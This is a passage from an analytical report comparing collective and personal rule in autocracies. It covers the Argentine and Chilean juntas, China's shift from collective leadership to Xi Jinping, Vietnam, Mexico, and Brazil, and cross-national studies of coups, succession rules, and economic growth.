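The two regimes killed at almost the same rate per capita if only victims documented by name are counted. Under the highest estimate, Argentina's rate was about 3.6 times Chile's. Using a different year's population would change these rates by perhaps a tenth, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how many Argentine victims are missing from the lists. Argentina's security forces hid bodies more systematically, so its actual rate was probably higher than Chile's. About 1,100 of Chile's victims disappeared, or 110 per million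 people, roughly a third of the rate that CONADEP documented in Argentina.

Even a large gap between the two countries' death rates would not show that juntas kill more than strongmen. Argentina faced larger guerrilla groups than Chile did, although its army had badly weakened them by 1977. Its officers had also watched the world condemn Chile's public arrests and executions, which gave them a reason to kill in secret. More than half of Chile's deaths came in the last months of 1973, when Pinochet was closest to being an equal of the junta's other three members. If only the later deaths are attributed to his personal rule, the rate under it was below 160 per million. This does not prove that his growing power saved lives, because the months after a coup tend to be the bloodiest under any kind of military ruler.

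Brazil's military government was also collegial, yet it killed a few hundred people in a country of about 100 million, so the number of rulers may explain little. Argentina refutes the claim that sharing power always restrains violence, but Argentina and Chile alone cannot show how much difference sharing power usually makes. They are more informative about how vetoes work. In both countries commanders blocked measures that needed their agreement, including laws, sales of companies and, in Chile in 1988, an attempt to stay in power. There is little sign that any of them used a veto to save prisoners in the secret jails.

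## China's collective leadership and its replacement by personal rule

Mao Zedong dominated China until he died in 1976, and his policies killed tens of millions of people. His successors, like Stalin's, wanted to prevent any later leader from doing the same, and they wrote down more rules than the Soviet leaders had. Between 2002 and 2012 a committee of nine men shared power fairly evenly, but by 2022 Xi Jinping was ruling alone.

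### Deng's explanation of what went wrong

Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, became China's most powerful leader in late 1978. In August 1980 he explained the Mao years in a speech to the Politburo, *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*. He argued that party committees had taken over decisions that belonged to governments and factories, and that a few secretaries had taken over the committees. The committees seldom voted, and officials kept their posts for life. Deng dated these problems to 1958 and 1959, when the party attacked members who had opposed rushing economic development.

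Deng blamed the system more than Mao's character. He said that sound institutions can restrain bad people and that unsound ones can push good people in the wrong direction. Mao had remarked that Stalin's abuses would have been impossible in Britain, France or the United States, yet he never fixed the same weakness in China. Deng's argument suited the party, which could condemn the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign of 1966 to 1976, without condemning Mao himself. It also suited Deng, whose speech announced that Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, would give up the premiership. By the next summer Hua had lost the party chairmanship too.

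Deng proposed that no leader should hold any office indefinitely and that party committees should settle major questions by majority vote, with the secretary casting one vote like any other member. He also called for impartial supervision of officials. But the discipline commission he mentioned belonged to the party, and he said the reforms were meant to strengthen the party's leadership.

The 1982 constitution limited the president, the premier and the head of the legislature to two consecutive five-year terms. It set no such limit for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the party set none for its general secretary. These were the two most powerful posts, whereas the presidency was largely ceremonial. Also in 1982, the party told ministers to retire at 65 and their deputies at 60, but made exceptions for its most senior leaders. The Politburo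 later had an unwritten age limit, which was 70 in 1997 and 68 from 2002. Qiao Shi, a rival of the general secretary, Jiang Zemin, had to retire under the 1997 limit, but Jiang stayed on at 71.

Shirk's *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) treats regular, peaceful succession as the centrepiece of these reforms. Jiang handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002 and Hu handed it to Xi in 2012, whereas no Soviet leader had retired on schedule.

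### Who decided in 1989

The Standing Committee, a smaller group within the Politburo, formally ran the party between Politburo meetings. In the spring of 1989, its five members disagreed about how to respond to the students occupying Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary, and Hu Qili opposed martial law. Li Peng, the premier, and Yao Yilin wanted it, and Qiao Shi took no clear side. They met at Deng's house on 17 May, and Deng decided in favour of martial law. Some accounts describe a tied vote, but Zhao wrote in his memoirs that there was no vote.

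Deng did not sit on the Standing Committee, so by his own principle of 1980 he should have had no vote. But he chaired the Military Commission, and in 1987 the leadership had secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him. He and a few other veterans, most of them over 80 and several officially retired, then chose Jiang to replace Zhao. On the night of 3 June the army fought its way into Beijing, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. The Central Committee dismissed Zhao three weeks later, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

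### Hu Jintao and the committee of nine

Power was most evenly shared under Hu, after Deng and most of the other veterans had died. Miller's *The Politburo Standing Committee under Hu Jintao* describes a structure designed to produce decisions by consensus and keep the oligarchy stable. Each member of the committee ran a field, such as the economy, propaganda or the police. The party did not always announce which member ran which field, and Miller had to infer Li Changchun's field from the events Li attended.

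Hu had less authority than Jiang. Official media had called Jiang the "core" of the leadership, but the Jamestown Foundation's *The Soapbox and the Truncheon* notes that they never gave Hu that title. Jiang also kept control of the Military Commission until 2004. Even in 2012, several of his protégés won seats on the Standing Committee, apparently at the expense of Hu's candidates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Political Factions and Spicy Ginger*.

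Critics complained that members of the Standing Committee ran their policy areas as private domains and did not interfere in one another's. Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw the police and courts, had followers throughout the oil industry and Sichuan province. Two generals who ran the army day to day, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, took bribes for promotions. Reform of the state companies stalled. In February 2012 a former police chief fled to an American consulate with evidence that Bo Xilai's wife had murdered a British businessman. Bo was a Politburo member who was campaigning for a place on the Standing Committee.

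The corruption was real, but the complaint of deadlock was somewhat exaggerated. The economy grew by about 10 percent a year under Hu, and when the financial crisis struck in 2008, the leadership agreed on an enormous stimulus within weeks. The committee could act fast when its members had no reason to block one another, but it found it much harder to take money or power away from one of them.

### How Xi gained control

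Xi's colleagues gave him a better start than Hu had. In November 2012 he took over the party and the Military Commission on the same day. The Standing Committee shrank from nine members to seven, and the official in charge of the police no longer had a seat on it.

Xi then began an anti-corruption campaign under his ally Wang Qishan. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou to life imprisonment, ending an unwritten rule that protected current and former members of the Standing Committee. Investigators also brought down Xu and Guo, as well as Hu's closest aide, and in 2017 they removed Sun Zhengcai, one of two men observers considered likely successors. The campaign has continued, and by October 2026 the party had punished 7.9 million people since 2012, including more than 960 senior officials, according to NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026).

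From late 2013 Xi created party commissions for national security, economic reform and the internet, and chaired them himself. The commissions took over decisions that other Standing Committee members had once handled, and the premier, Li Keqiang, lost much of his influence over economic policy. In 2015 and 2016 Xi broke up the four powerful departments that had run the army and replaced its seven regional commands with five. The chiefs of the old departments and commands had been able to build their own followings, and the new bodies answered directly to the Military Commission.

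In 2016 the party named Xi its "core". At the 2017 congress it promoted nobody young enough to succeed him, and in March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. This changed little in law, since he could already lead the party and the army indefinitely. But officials who had hoped to wait for the next leader no longer had a successor in view. In 2022 Xi took a third term as general secretary, at 69, and filled the Standing Committee with his own allies. Li and another possible counterweight, Wang Yang, both retired at 67.

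The latest purges have hit people whom Xi himself promoted. In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Military Commission. In January 2026 investigators detained Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, and Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman, whose father had fought alongside Xi's. In September, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported the charges as forming cliques, disloyalty, and taking bribes for promotions. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that their removal left only two active members on a commission that once had seven. They are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who runs discipline inspections in the armed forces.

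In late October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, and Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the meeting's official communiqué, lists those expelled by name. Sixteen were military cases, including that of Zhong Shaojun, who had worked as Xi's aide since Xi governed Zhejiang province in the 2000s. Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members the party had chosen in 2022 attended the meeting. The communiqué also directs leadership teams to follow their rules for joint decisions and to regulate how the person in charge uses his power, much as Deng had asked in 1980. But the same sentence of the communiqué calls for stronger central leadership, so these limits apply to everyone except Xi.

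Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026) reports the official defence that the purges removed serious hidden dangers, and analysts' view that they were clearing the way for Xi to extend his rule. Both explanations could be true. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the purges have left key military posts empty. The next party congress will meet in the second half of 2027. Loo (2026), in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, reports that Xi is widely expected to seek a fourth term, and few observers expect him to name a successor.

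### Why nobody stopped him

One explanation is that the rules had never really bound the people at the top. Most were customs, and the written term limit covered the least important of Xi's three posts:

| Limit on the leader | Basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two terms as president | Constitution of 1982 | The legislature abolished it in 2018 |
| Two terms as party leader | Custom only | Xi took a third term in 2022 |
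| Retirement from the Politburo at 68 | Custom, from 2002 | Xi stayed at 69 and kept Zhang Youxia at 72 |
| A successor in place five years ahead | Custom | The party promoted nobody in 2017 or 2022 |
| No prosecution of Standing Committee members | Custom | Zhou went to prison for life |

While Hu was still in office, Miller observed that the party constitution did not explicitly require Xi to keep Hu's arrangements. The lack of such a requirement explains how Xi could discard them, but not why Hu, who worked under the same weak rules, left office on time.

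Another explanation is that the party's leaders wanted someone strong enough to end the corruption and drift of the Hu years. The arrangements of 2012 support this, because Xi's predecessors and colleagues agreed to them before he had much power of his own. Hu could have stayed on as head of the Military Commission for two years, as Jiang had done, but chose not to. However, the party keeps its discussions secret, so there is little evidence of anyone's motives. Even if the leaders wanted someone strong enough to jail Zhou Yongkang, they may not have wanted him to be able to stay for life and jail them too.

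Alternatively, Xi may simply have outmanoeuvred his colleagues. His early targets were easy ones. Zhou had already retired, the corruption was real, and anyone who defended a corrupt man would have invited an investigation himself. Each success made the next harder to resist, much as Svolik's account of how a leader becomes secure would predict. Not all observers noticed the change. Miller's *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi Jinping as General Secretary* pointed out that state media still showed Xi's Politburo working as a collective, as Hu's had. State media were very unlikely to report a breach of the party's own principles, though the regular meetings did continue.

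These explanations probably apply to different years. The leadership gave Xi unusual power in 2012, he used it to take much more by 2018, and the rules gave his colleagues no safe way to take it back. Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him because the KGB and the army were willing to help, but Xi had replaced the leaders of China's army and security services within a few years.

### What changed in policy

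In the 1980s Deng had to bargain over economic reform with Chen Yun, another party veteran, who wanted to keep central planning. Reform was slow and untidy as a result, with factories selling part of their output at planned prices and the rest at market prices. But caution was sometimes right. When Deng pushed for rapid price reform in 1988, it caused panic buying and inflation of nearly 20 percent, and the government retreated. In the late 1990s Jiang's premier, Zhu Rongji, closed or sold thousands of state companies and laid off more than 20 million workers. Under Hu such reforms slowed.

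In 2013 Xi's leadership promised to give markets a "decisive role", and many economists hoped that his growing power would let him overrule the state companies and ministries that had blocked Hu. Instead, according to an analysis from the University of Oregon, he concentrated resources in state companies and suppressed private ones. He also slowed and often reversed Deng's reforms, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. Concentrating power removed the obstacles to reform, but also the people who could have held Xi to his promise. Growth has roughly halved since Hu's time, though debt, an ageing population and a collapse in the property market would have slowed it under any government.

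China's responses to two epidemics also differed. In early 2003, officials hid the spread of SARS, a deadly lung disease, for months. In April the new leadership under Hu dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, began publishing more honest figures and contained the disease by summer. In 2020 Xi's government also began by concealing the spread of Covid-19, then contained it with strict lockdowns. This policy was very successful at first. If Chinese people had died at the American rate over the next three years, more than four million would have died.

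In 2022 the Omicron variant spread too easily for lockdowns to stop it without doing too much harm. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown. In May the Standing Committee ordered officials to fight any doubts about the zero-Covid policy, which had become closely associated with Xi. Li Keqiang warned some 100,000 officials about the damage to the economy but could not change the policy. During those months the government also left many people over 80 without booster shots and refused to import more effective foreign vaccines. After street protests in November, it dropped most restrictions within two weeks, in the middle of winter. Outside researchers estimate that one to two million people died in the following two months.

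Personal rule probably made this reversal later and more abrupt than it needed to be. SARS is an imperfect comparison because it spread less easily and the leadership could defeat it without abandoning a policy its leader had identified himself with. The same problem may recur on a smaller scale. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told NPR that the newest inspections could make local officials more cautious and less willing to experiment. Many of the reforms of the 1980s began as local experiments.

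Defenders of Xi can fairly object that rule from 1978 to 2012 was not simply collective, because Deng was never fully checked either. He brought down two general secretaries he had chosen himself, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao in 1989. In September 1986 he listed quick decisions among the advantages of China's system and warned that too much emphasis on checks and balances could cause problems. But Deng's colleagues did sometimes obstruct him. Chen Yun and his allies held back reform for almost three years after 1989, and at 87 Deng had to tour southern China to rally provincial leaders against them. Xi faces no such opponents. The fairest comparison is between Xi and Hu Jintao, and it covers only one decade of genuinely shared rule.

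### Vietnam's four top posts

Vietnam's Communist Party divided power more clearly than China's. In China, one person has usually held the top party, state and military posts since the 1990s. DW's *Is Vietnam becoming more like China?* (2026) describes the "four pillars" that Vietnam preferred: a party chief, a president, a prime minister and the National Assembly. Vietnam's Central Committee was also more willing to overrule the Politburo. In 2012 it refused to discipline the prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung, although the Politburo had asked it to.

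These customs weakened gradually. Nguyen Phu Trong, the party chief, also took over the presidency in 2018 after the president died. In 2021 he won a third term as party chief despite a two-term norm. His minister of public security, To Lam, carried out an anti-corruption campaign that removed many of To Lam's potential rivals. To Lam succeeded Trong in 2024 and briefly held both posts, until colleagues pressured him into giving up the presidency.

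On 7 April 2026, all 495 deputies present in Vietnam's National Assembly voted to make To Lam president again (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Nguyen (2026), in *Can Vietnam's powerful new leadership deliver its development goals?*, notes that earlier mergers of the presidency and the party leadership only filled vacancies, whereas this one is for a full five-year term. To Lam's home province, Hung Yen, has 3.5 percent of the population but 10 percent of the seats on the Central Committee, according to Fulcrum's *To Lam's Consolidation of Power*.

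Fulcrum sees some benefit in this. During Trong's campaign, officials avoided decisions for fear of later investigations, but under To Lam's protection they have restarted many delayed building projects. That protection could also shelter corrupt allies, and fewer people can now warn To Lam of a mistake. Unlike Xi, he has so far not purged the army's senior generals, and DW doubts that he dominates his party as much as Xi does. In November 2026 he still held both posts and was calling for proposals to amend the constitution, according to Viet Nam News' *Top leader calls for strict enforcement of Constitution, preparation for comprehensive amendments* (2026).

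## Which rules kept one member from taking over

Xi Jinping could ignore China's retirement customs because nobody with enough power insisted on them. Mexico's presidents and Brazil's military presidents also ruled without fair elections, but they left office on schedule, and in both countries somebody had the power to make them leave.

### Mexico's single term

Mexico had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, and Porfirio Díaz later dominated it from 1876 to 1911 through force and rigged elections. After the revolution that overthrew him, the constitution of 1917 limited presidents to one term. Álvaro Obregón, a former president, got this limit loosened and won the election of 1928, but a Catholic militant shot and killed him before he took office.

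According to Boix and Svolik's *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Obregón's death left no general strong enough to seize power alone. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, barred the top generals from running and in 1929 brought the main political groups into one national party, later called the PRI. About a quarter of the army rebelled and lost. Calles then controlled the next few presidents from behind the scenes. But Mexico restored the full ban on re-election in 1933, and Lázaro Cárdenas, who became president in 1934, replaced Calles's allies in the government and the army. In 1936 he exiled Calles to the United States.

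Starting with Cárdenas, eleven Mexican presidents in a row left after one six-year term. Each dominated the party while in office and chose its next candidate, who always won until 2000. The next president was the main enforcer of the one-term limit, since he took over the army and thousands of appointments on his first day and had a strong reason to keep his predecessor from interfering.

Politicians waiting for a post also had a stake in Mexico's ban on re-electing presidents, because an extra term would have made them all wait longer. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that parties and elections help dictators by giving supporters a reason to stay loyal rather than plot. When friends of President Miguel Alemán suggested keeping him on after 1952, former presidents including Cárdenas opposed the idea, and it failed. Campaigns in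 1964 and 1991 to end the ban also failed, according to Wikipedia's *Sexenio (Mexico)*. A president could not easily have used soldiers to stay in office, since the army had played little visible part in politics from Alemán's time on, according to Country Studies' *The Alemán Sexenio, 1946-52*.

Naming a successor can be dangerous because it gives one person both the means and a motive to take over early. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, call this the crown prince effect. Mexican presidents reduced the danger by naming their candidate only about a year before they left office, when he had little reason to hurry.

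### Brazil's generals

Brazil's armed forces overthrew President João Goulart in 1964, and five generals then held the presidency in turn until 1985. Each had a fixed term, but the regime kept changing its length. Congress extended the term of the first, Humberto Castelo Branco, by more than a year, and the last, João Figueiredo, served six years. Artur da Costa e Silva was the only one who did not finish his term. After he had a stroke in August 1969, the three service ministers kept the civilian vice-president from taking over, governed for two months and consulted the generals, who settled on Emílio Médici.

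In Brazil the other generals, above all those in the army's high command, made sure each president left office. Each president retired from active duty, and Castelo Branco limited an officer's total time as a general to twelve years, so no commander could spend decades building a following. Congress or an electoral college formally elected the president, but until 1985 they accepted the military's choice. Castelo Branco could not stop Costa e Silva, his war minister, from succeeding him.

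Later presidents had more say over who succeeded them. In October 1977 Ernesto Geisel dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, who wanted the presidency. Frota called the high command to Brasília, but Geisel's aides met the generals at the airport and took them to the presidential palace instead. Geisel's chosen successor, Figueiredo, took over on schedule in 1979.

### What a council can and cannot do

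Boix and Svolik offer a theory of why a ruler might accept a council, party or legislature that limits him. It starts with allies who, as in Svolik's account of power grabs, can threaten the ruler only with rebellion. In a bad year he has no benefits to share, but when he says so, his allies cannot tell whether he is lying. To deter him from lying, they must be ready to support a challenger whenever he says he has nothing to share, even if he is telling the truth.

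A council that sees the accounts removes this problem. The ruler then keeps his promise as long as:

chance that a rebellion would succeed × value of his future in office ≥ what he would gain by cheating now

Because of the council, an honest ruler no longer faces a possible rebellion in every bad year, so his future in office is more valuable and he has more to lose by cheating. But the council does not make a rebellion more likely to succeed. That depends on how much power the ruler has without his allies.

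If governing takes 60 percent of all the power in a country, a ruler with 20 percent needs allies with another 40, and people outside the government hold the remaining 40. A challenger who united all the outsiders would still need 20 percent more, which means winning over half the ruler's allies. If the ruler's own share grew to 30 percent, he would need fewer allies, and the challenger would have to win over two-thirds of them. If it grew to 40 percent, the challenger would need all of them. Power sharing eventually breaks down as the ruler grows stronger, but a council lets it survive some shifts in power that would otherwise have ended it.

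The Soviet Politburo fits this account. Stalin stopped consulting it because his colleagues could no longer remove him, even though its formal rules had hardly changed. As his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, the men around him began meeting regularly without him in a government committee with clear rules. They met 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952, and these meetings became a basis for collective leadership after he died.

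Boix and Svolik also compared dictatorships around the world. Since 1950, the share with a legislature has fallen below 60 percent only in the mid-1970s, and from 1950 to 1990 between 80 and 90 percent had at least one party. Leaders with an elected legislature lasted 8.5 years in office on average, compared with 6.1 for those without one. After allowing for wealth, growth and other differences, having a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it was without one.

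That effect is suspiciously large. Leaders who had taken power by force tended to close their legislatures, and they may have faced more coups anyway. Longer tenure also doesn't necessarily show group rule, since a legislature might keep a leader in office by reassuring his colleagues without giving them much power over him.

### When a coup fails

Colleagues who rely on the threat of a coup to restrain a leader may strengthen that leader if they try one and fail. *The Rush to Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, and its online appendix cover dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, using the Geddes score of personal power, which runs from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 when a leader survived one. In the paper's model of the three years before and after a failed coup, the score falls slightly beforehand,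 then climbs from about 0.37 to 0.50 within two years.

Leaders who face coups may differ from those who do not, so Timoneda and his colleagues also compared 23 survivors with a weighted blend of other leaders whose scores had followed a similar path. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' scores were about 0.06 higher than the blend's. Scores did not jump this way after failed assassinations or the start of civil wars, which suggests that leaders were not using just any violent event as an excuse. A failed coup identifies the leader's enemies inside the regime and discourages others from trying. The leaders' gains were mostly in the security forces, where they promoted loyal officers and purged others. The long-run effect was weaker and statistically less certain.

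In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène took power in 1965 at the head of a 26-member Council of the Revolution. When he found himself outnumbered on the council in 1967, he stopped calling meetings and made decisions in his cabinet instead. The army chief, Tahar Zbiri, knew what Boumédiène was doing and protested, then sent tanks towards Algiers that December, but loyal forces stopped them. Zbiri's failure allowed Boumédiène to complete his takeover by abolishing the general staff and taking direct command of the army. By 1970 the council had shrunk to 14 members.

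Khrushchev's colleagues had a similar experience in 1957, when their attempt to remove him left him stronger. A coup is therefore a poor way to enforce a bargain, even when the threat of one is useful. Colleagues are safer if they can remove a leader by a vote that the army will respect, or if he has to leave on a known date.

### Rules that name a successor

Almost every autocracy has institutions that look like limits on the leader. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) reports that between 1946 and 2008, autocracies had a ruling party 87 percent of the time, a legislature 85 percent of the time and a constitution 93 percent of the time. She argues that these institutions restrain a leader only if they give someone else real power.

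Her main example compares Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single ruling party, a working legislature and regular elections. Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and make the vice-president the successor, and its presidents usually kept the same people in the top cabinet posts for some time. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré had no term limit and no clear successor. For more than half his time in office, the posts of prime minister and defence minister did not exist, and when he did appoint defence ministers he replaced them often. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved his party. Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985, and his party still governs. Nyerere left by choice, so his departure is weak evidence of the rules' effect. But when President John Magufuli died in 2021, his vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took over as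 the constitution required.

Meng also studied 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from independence to 2010. According to Wescott's 2021 review of the book, regimes that had constitutional succession rules and shared out senior posts lasted longer, faced fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to change leaders peacefully. Term limits mattered much less, because they do not determine who comes next. In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), Meng argues that a good succession rule must let the old leader leave safely and give the new one enough power to take over. In a talk at the New Economic School in Moscow, she said that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession between 1946 and 2015.

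A term limit may have worked in Mexico but not in China because Mexico also had a way of choosing a successor, who soon had the power to enforce the limit. By 2018 China had a limit on the presidency but nobody waiting to take over.

### Six regimes compared

The six longest-lasting arrangements in these histories differ on five features that could plausibly stop one member from taking over:

| Regime | Separate power bases | Larger body able to arbitrate | Fixed exit dates | What colleagues knew | Control of armed force |
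|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, 1297–1797 | Noble families' wealth and votes | The Great Council | None for the doge; a year or less for most senior posts | A great deal, since councillors worked beside the doge | The councils |
| USSR, 1964–82 | Army, KGB and ministries under different leaders | The Central Committee, seldom used | None | Much, though a few men settled some major questions | The defence minister and the head of the KGB |
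| Chile, 1973–90 | Four armed services | None until the constitutional court of 1981 | None until the 1980 constitution | Every draft law, but less about the secret police | Each commander had his own service; Pinochet also had the secret police |
| China, 1982–2012 | Policy fields and personal followings | Party veterans, while they lived | Written for the presidency, customary for the party leader | Limited knowledge of one another's fields | The chairman of the Military Commission |
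| Mexico, 1934–2000 | Unions, peasant leagues and state party bosses | The party, informally | One six-year term | Much, but not whom he would choose as successor | The president, until his term ended |
| Brazil, 1964–85 | Regional commands and three services | The generals, led by the army high command | Yes, but of changing length | Much, through contacts among senior officers | Serving generals, under a retired president |

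These entries are rough judgements, and six regimes are too few to show how much each feature contributed. Still, Venice, Mexico and Brazil all regularly gave someone other than the leader a reason and an accepted way to restrain him. The Great Council could tighten the doge's oath each time a doge died, Mexico's next president took over the state, and Brazil's generals had colleagues waiting for promotion. The Soviet leaders had no such regular opportunity, and Brezhnev was restrained mainly because other men ran the army and the police.

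None of the five features was enough by itself. Rome's triumvirs and Sudan's generals had separate armies and used them against each other. Chile's other commanders kept their own forces but still lost the executive to Pinochet. A larger body did not help Kamenev in 1925, because Stalin's supporters filled the party congress. Stalin's rivals also knew a good deal about what he was doing, but this did not stop him. China's written term limit applied to the presidency, not to the more powerful post of party general secretary. Its veterans restrained Jiang and Hu, but only for a while. *In the Shadows of Great Men* argues that this is typical of autocracies, where an ageing leader's plans for the succession check the next leaders only temporarily.

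### Did the rules matter, or only the balance of power?

Some of the restraint credited to rules may have come from an even balance of power. Calles founded Mexico's party when no general could dominate the others, and Meng finds that leaders who start out weak are the most likely to accept limits. Boix and Svolik find that a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance each year of creating one if his country's economy was diversified, but only 1 in 28 if it exported a single product, perhaps because he could seize that income and needed fewer allies. Autocrats also seem more willing to appoint a vice-president when the risk of a coup is already low. If so, some of the stability that follows these appointments would have existed without them.

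Meng and colleagues describe a related problem in states with weak institutions. A ruler there cannot credibly promise to respect those institutions, so the people he governs with want guns to protect their share of power. But they could also use the guns to overthrow him, which gives him a reason not to share power in the first place.

Meng's best answer to the objection is to compare only leaders who began weak. Meng finds that the weak leaders who accepted limits faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than those who didn't. Restricting the comparison this way removes the most obvious difference between the two groups, their initial strength, but perhaps not every difference, because the leaders who accepted limits may have had stronger or more united colleagues.

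Mexico is better evidence that rules can have an effect of their own. By the middle of the twentieth century, a president held far more power than anyone else during his term. He could dismiss governors, direct Congress and choose his successor, but he still left office when his term ended. Because the date was fixed, everyone knew when to transfer their loyalty, and control of the army and appointments passed to a new president before the old one could make himself permanent. The rule began when power was fairly evenly balanced, but it then restored that balance every six years.

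Rules like Mexico's are therefore most useful to a group whose members are still roughly equal. According to Wescott's review, African leaders usually adopted succession rules in their first year in office, and the rules typically stayed in force. If members wait until one of them is clearly ahead, they will need his consent to adopt such rules.

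## Growth, repression, killing and war across autocracies

Mexico's one-term rule stopped any president from ruling for long, but that doesn't show that ordinary Mexicans lived better because of it. Comparing Mexico with a personal dictatorship such as Zaire can't settle the question, because the two countries differed in far more than their rules of succession. Economists and political scientists have therefore compared autocracies around the world to see whether those that restrain their leaders grow faster, abuse fewer people or start fewer wars. One-person rule looks worse on most of these measures, though often by less, and less reliably, than its reputation suggests. Mass killing is the main exception, because some of the worst episodes since 1950 began while leaders were fighting their own colleagues.

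### Economic growth

Between 1961 and 2010, economies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones, according to Blattman and colleagues. The first two rates are nearly the same, and the third is about one percentage point lower. If two countries started equally rich, a one-point gap in growth would leave the faster-growing one about 64 percent richer than the other after fifty years.

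These averages could mislead, because personalist rulers may have governed countries that would have grown slowly under anyone. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimate whether a country's income rises or falls, relative to its own usual level, when it moves from one kind of regime to another. Their model controls for whatever affected all countries in a given year, such as a jump in the price of oil, and for the country's income in the previous four years. Governments often fall during slumps, so without the second control the estimates might count a recession as the effect of the dictator it brought to power.

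The answer depends on how one measures personal rule:

| Measure of personal rule | Income in the first year, compared with an institutionalized autocracy | Unlikely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Sumner and Gandhi's measure | 1.0 to 1.1 percent lower | Yes |
| Henisz's count of veto players | 0.9 percent lower | Yes |
| Geddes categories | 0.6 percent lower | No |
| Geddes score | 0.1 percent higher | No |
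| Polity's constraints on the executive | 0.1 percent higher | No |
| V-Dem's presidentialism index | 0.2 percent higher | No |

Two of the six measures show a clear penalty, a third suggests one, and the other three show none. Any penalty could become large over time, because income lost in one year carries over into the next. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), the study whose method Blattman and colleagues borrowed, estimated that becoming a democracy raised income by just under 1 percent in the first year and by about 20 percent after 25 years.

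More consistently, institutionalized autocracies did not do significantly worse than democracies on any of the six measures. If autocracy does slow growth, the damage seems to come from regimes where nobody checks the ruler. The pattern holds when Blattman and colleagues leave out planned economies, drop countries one at a time or control for the leader's time in office.

It also does not seem to matter much whether an autocracy is fully closed or a hybrid that holds partly competitive elections. However, *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) extends the same method to 2024 and finds that hybrid regimes have about 20 percent lower income per person. Some hybrids, such as Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, are also highly personalist, which may explain part of the disagreement.

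The Geddes score shows no growth penalty, which is awkward for the case against one-man rule because that score most closely follows a leader's grip on his party and security forces. A possible explanation comes from the political scientist Joan Timoneda, who found in 2024 that growth was worse only under leaders who scored above 0.85 on a 0-to-1 scale of personal power. Blattman and colleagues split the Geddes score at its midpoint, so their personalist half mixes a few extreme cases with many moderately powerful leaders, whose ordinary growth could hide the damage done by the extreme ones. They also ran a version that treats every increase in the score alike, but it too could miss harm that begins only near the top.

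If Timoneda is right, colleagues can protect the economy without being their leader's equals, as long as they keep him from taking all the power. Brezhnev's Politburo would then have restrained him enough. But few leaders are likely to score above 0.85, so a handful of disastrous regimes could account for the result.

The evidence on why unchecked rule might slow growth also changes with the measure. On Sumner and Gandhi's measure, private investment is about 4 percent lower in the first year of personalist rule, while public investment barely changes. This fits the argument that people will not build factories if no party or legislature would stop the ruler from seizing them. Productivity is about 1.3 percent lower, and the chance of riots in a given year is 9 percentage points higher, against an average of 25 percent. On the veto-player measure, the differences are more in public services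 and war: under unchecked rule, fewer children go to school, more die young, the state collects less tax, and civil war is more likely. Neither measure shows a reliable difference in inflation, trade or market reforms.

A single cause should produce similar results however one measures it, so these differences are a reason for caution. Because the study also counts small unchecked groups as personalist, it provides little evidence about the effects of replacing one unchecked ruler with five.

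### Swings in policy

Average growth rates don't show how much results vary from one ruler to the next. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, argue that a dictatorship can make large policy changes only when both the leader and the elite who keep him in office agree. In a party or military regime, members of that elite have risen through an organization and hold a range of views, so they and the leader often fail to agree. A personalist ruler picks supporters who think as he does and removes those who resist, so he can change policy whenever he likes.

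The best evidence on how much individual rulers matter comes from their deaths. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth shifts unusually far afterwards, the leaders themselves were probably affecting it. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death and found unusually large shifts in autocracies but not in democracies. The shifts were largest where leaders had faced the fewest constraints.

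This test suggests that constraints make it less important who is in charge. If so, sharing power protects a country against a disastrous ruler but gives up the chance of an unusually able one. The test does not show that unconstrained rulers are worse on average, because it detects change in either direction, and some of the deaths ended a run of bad policy while others ended a run of good policy.

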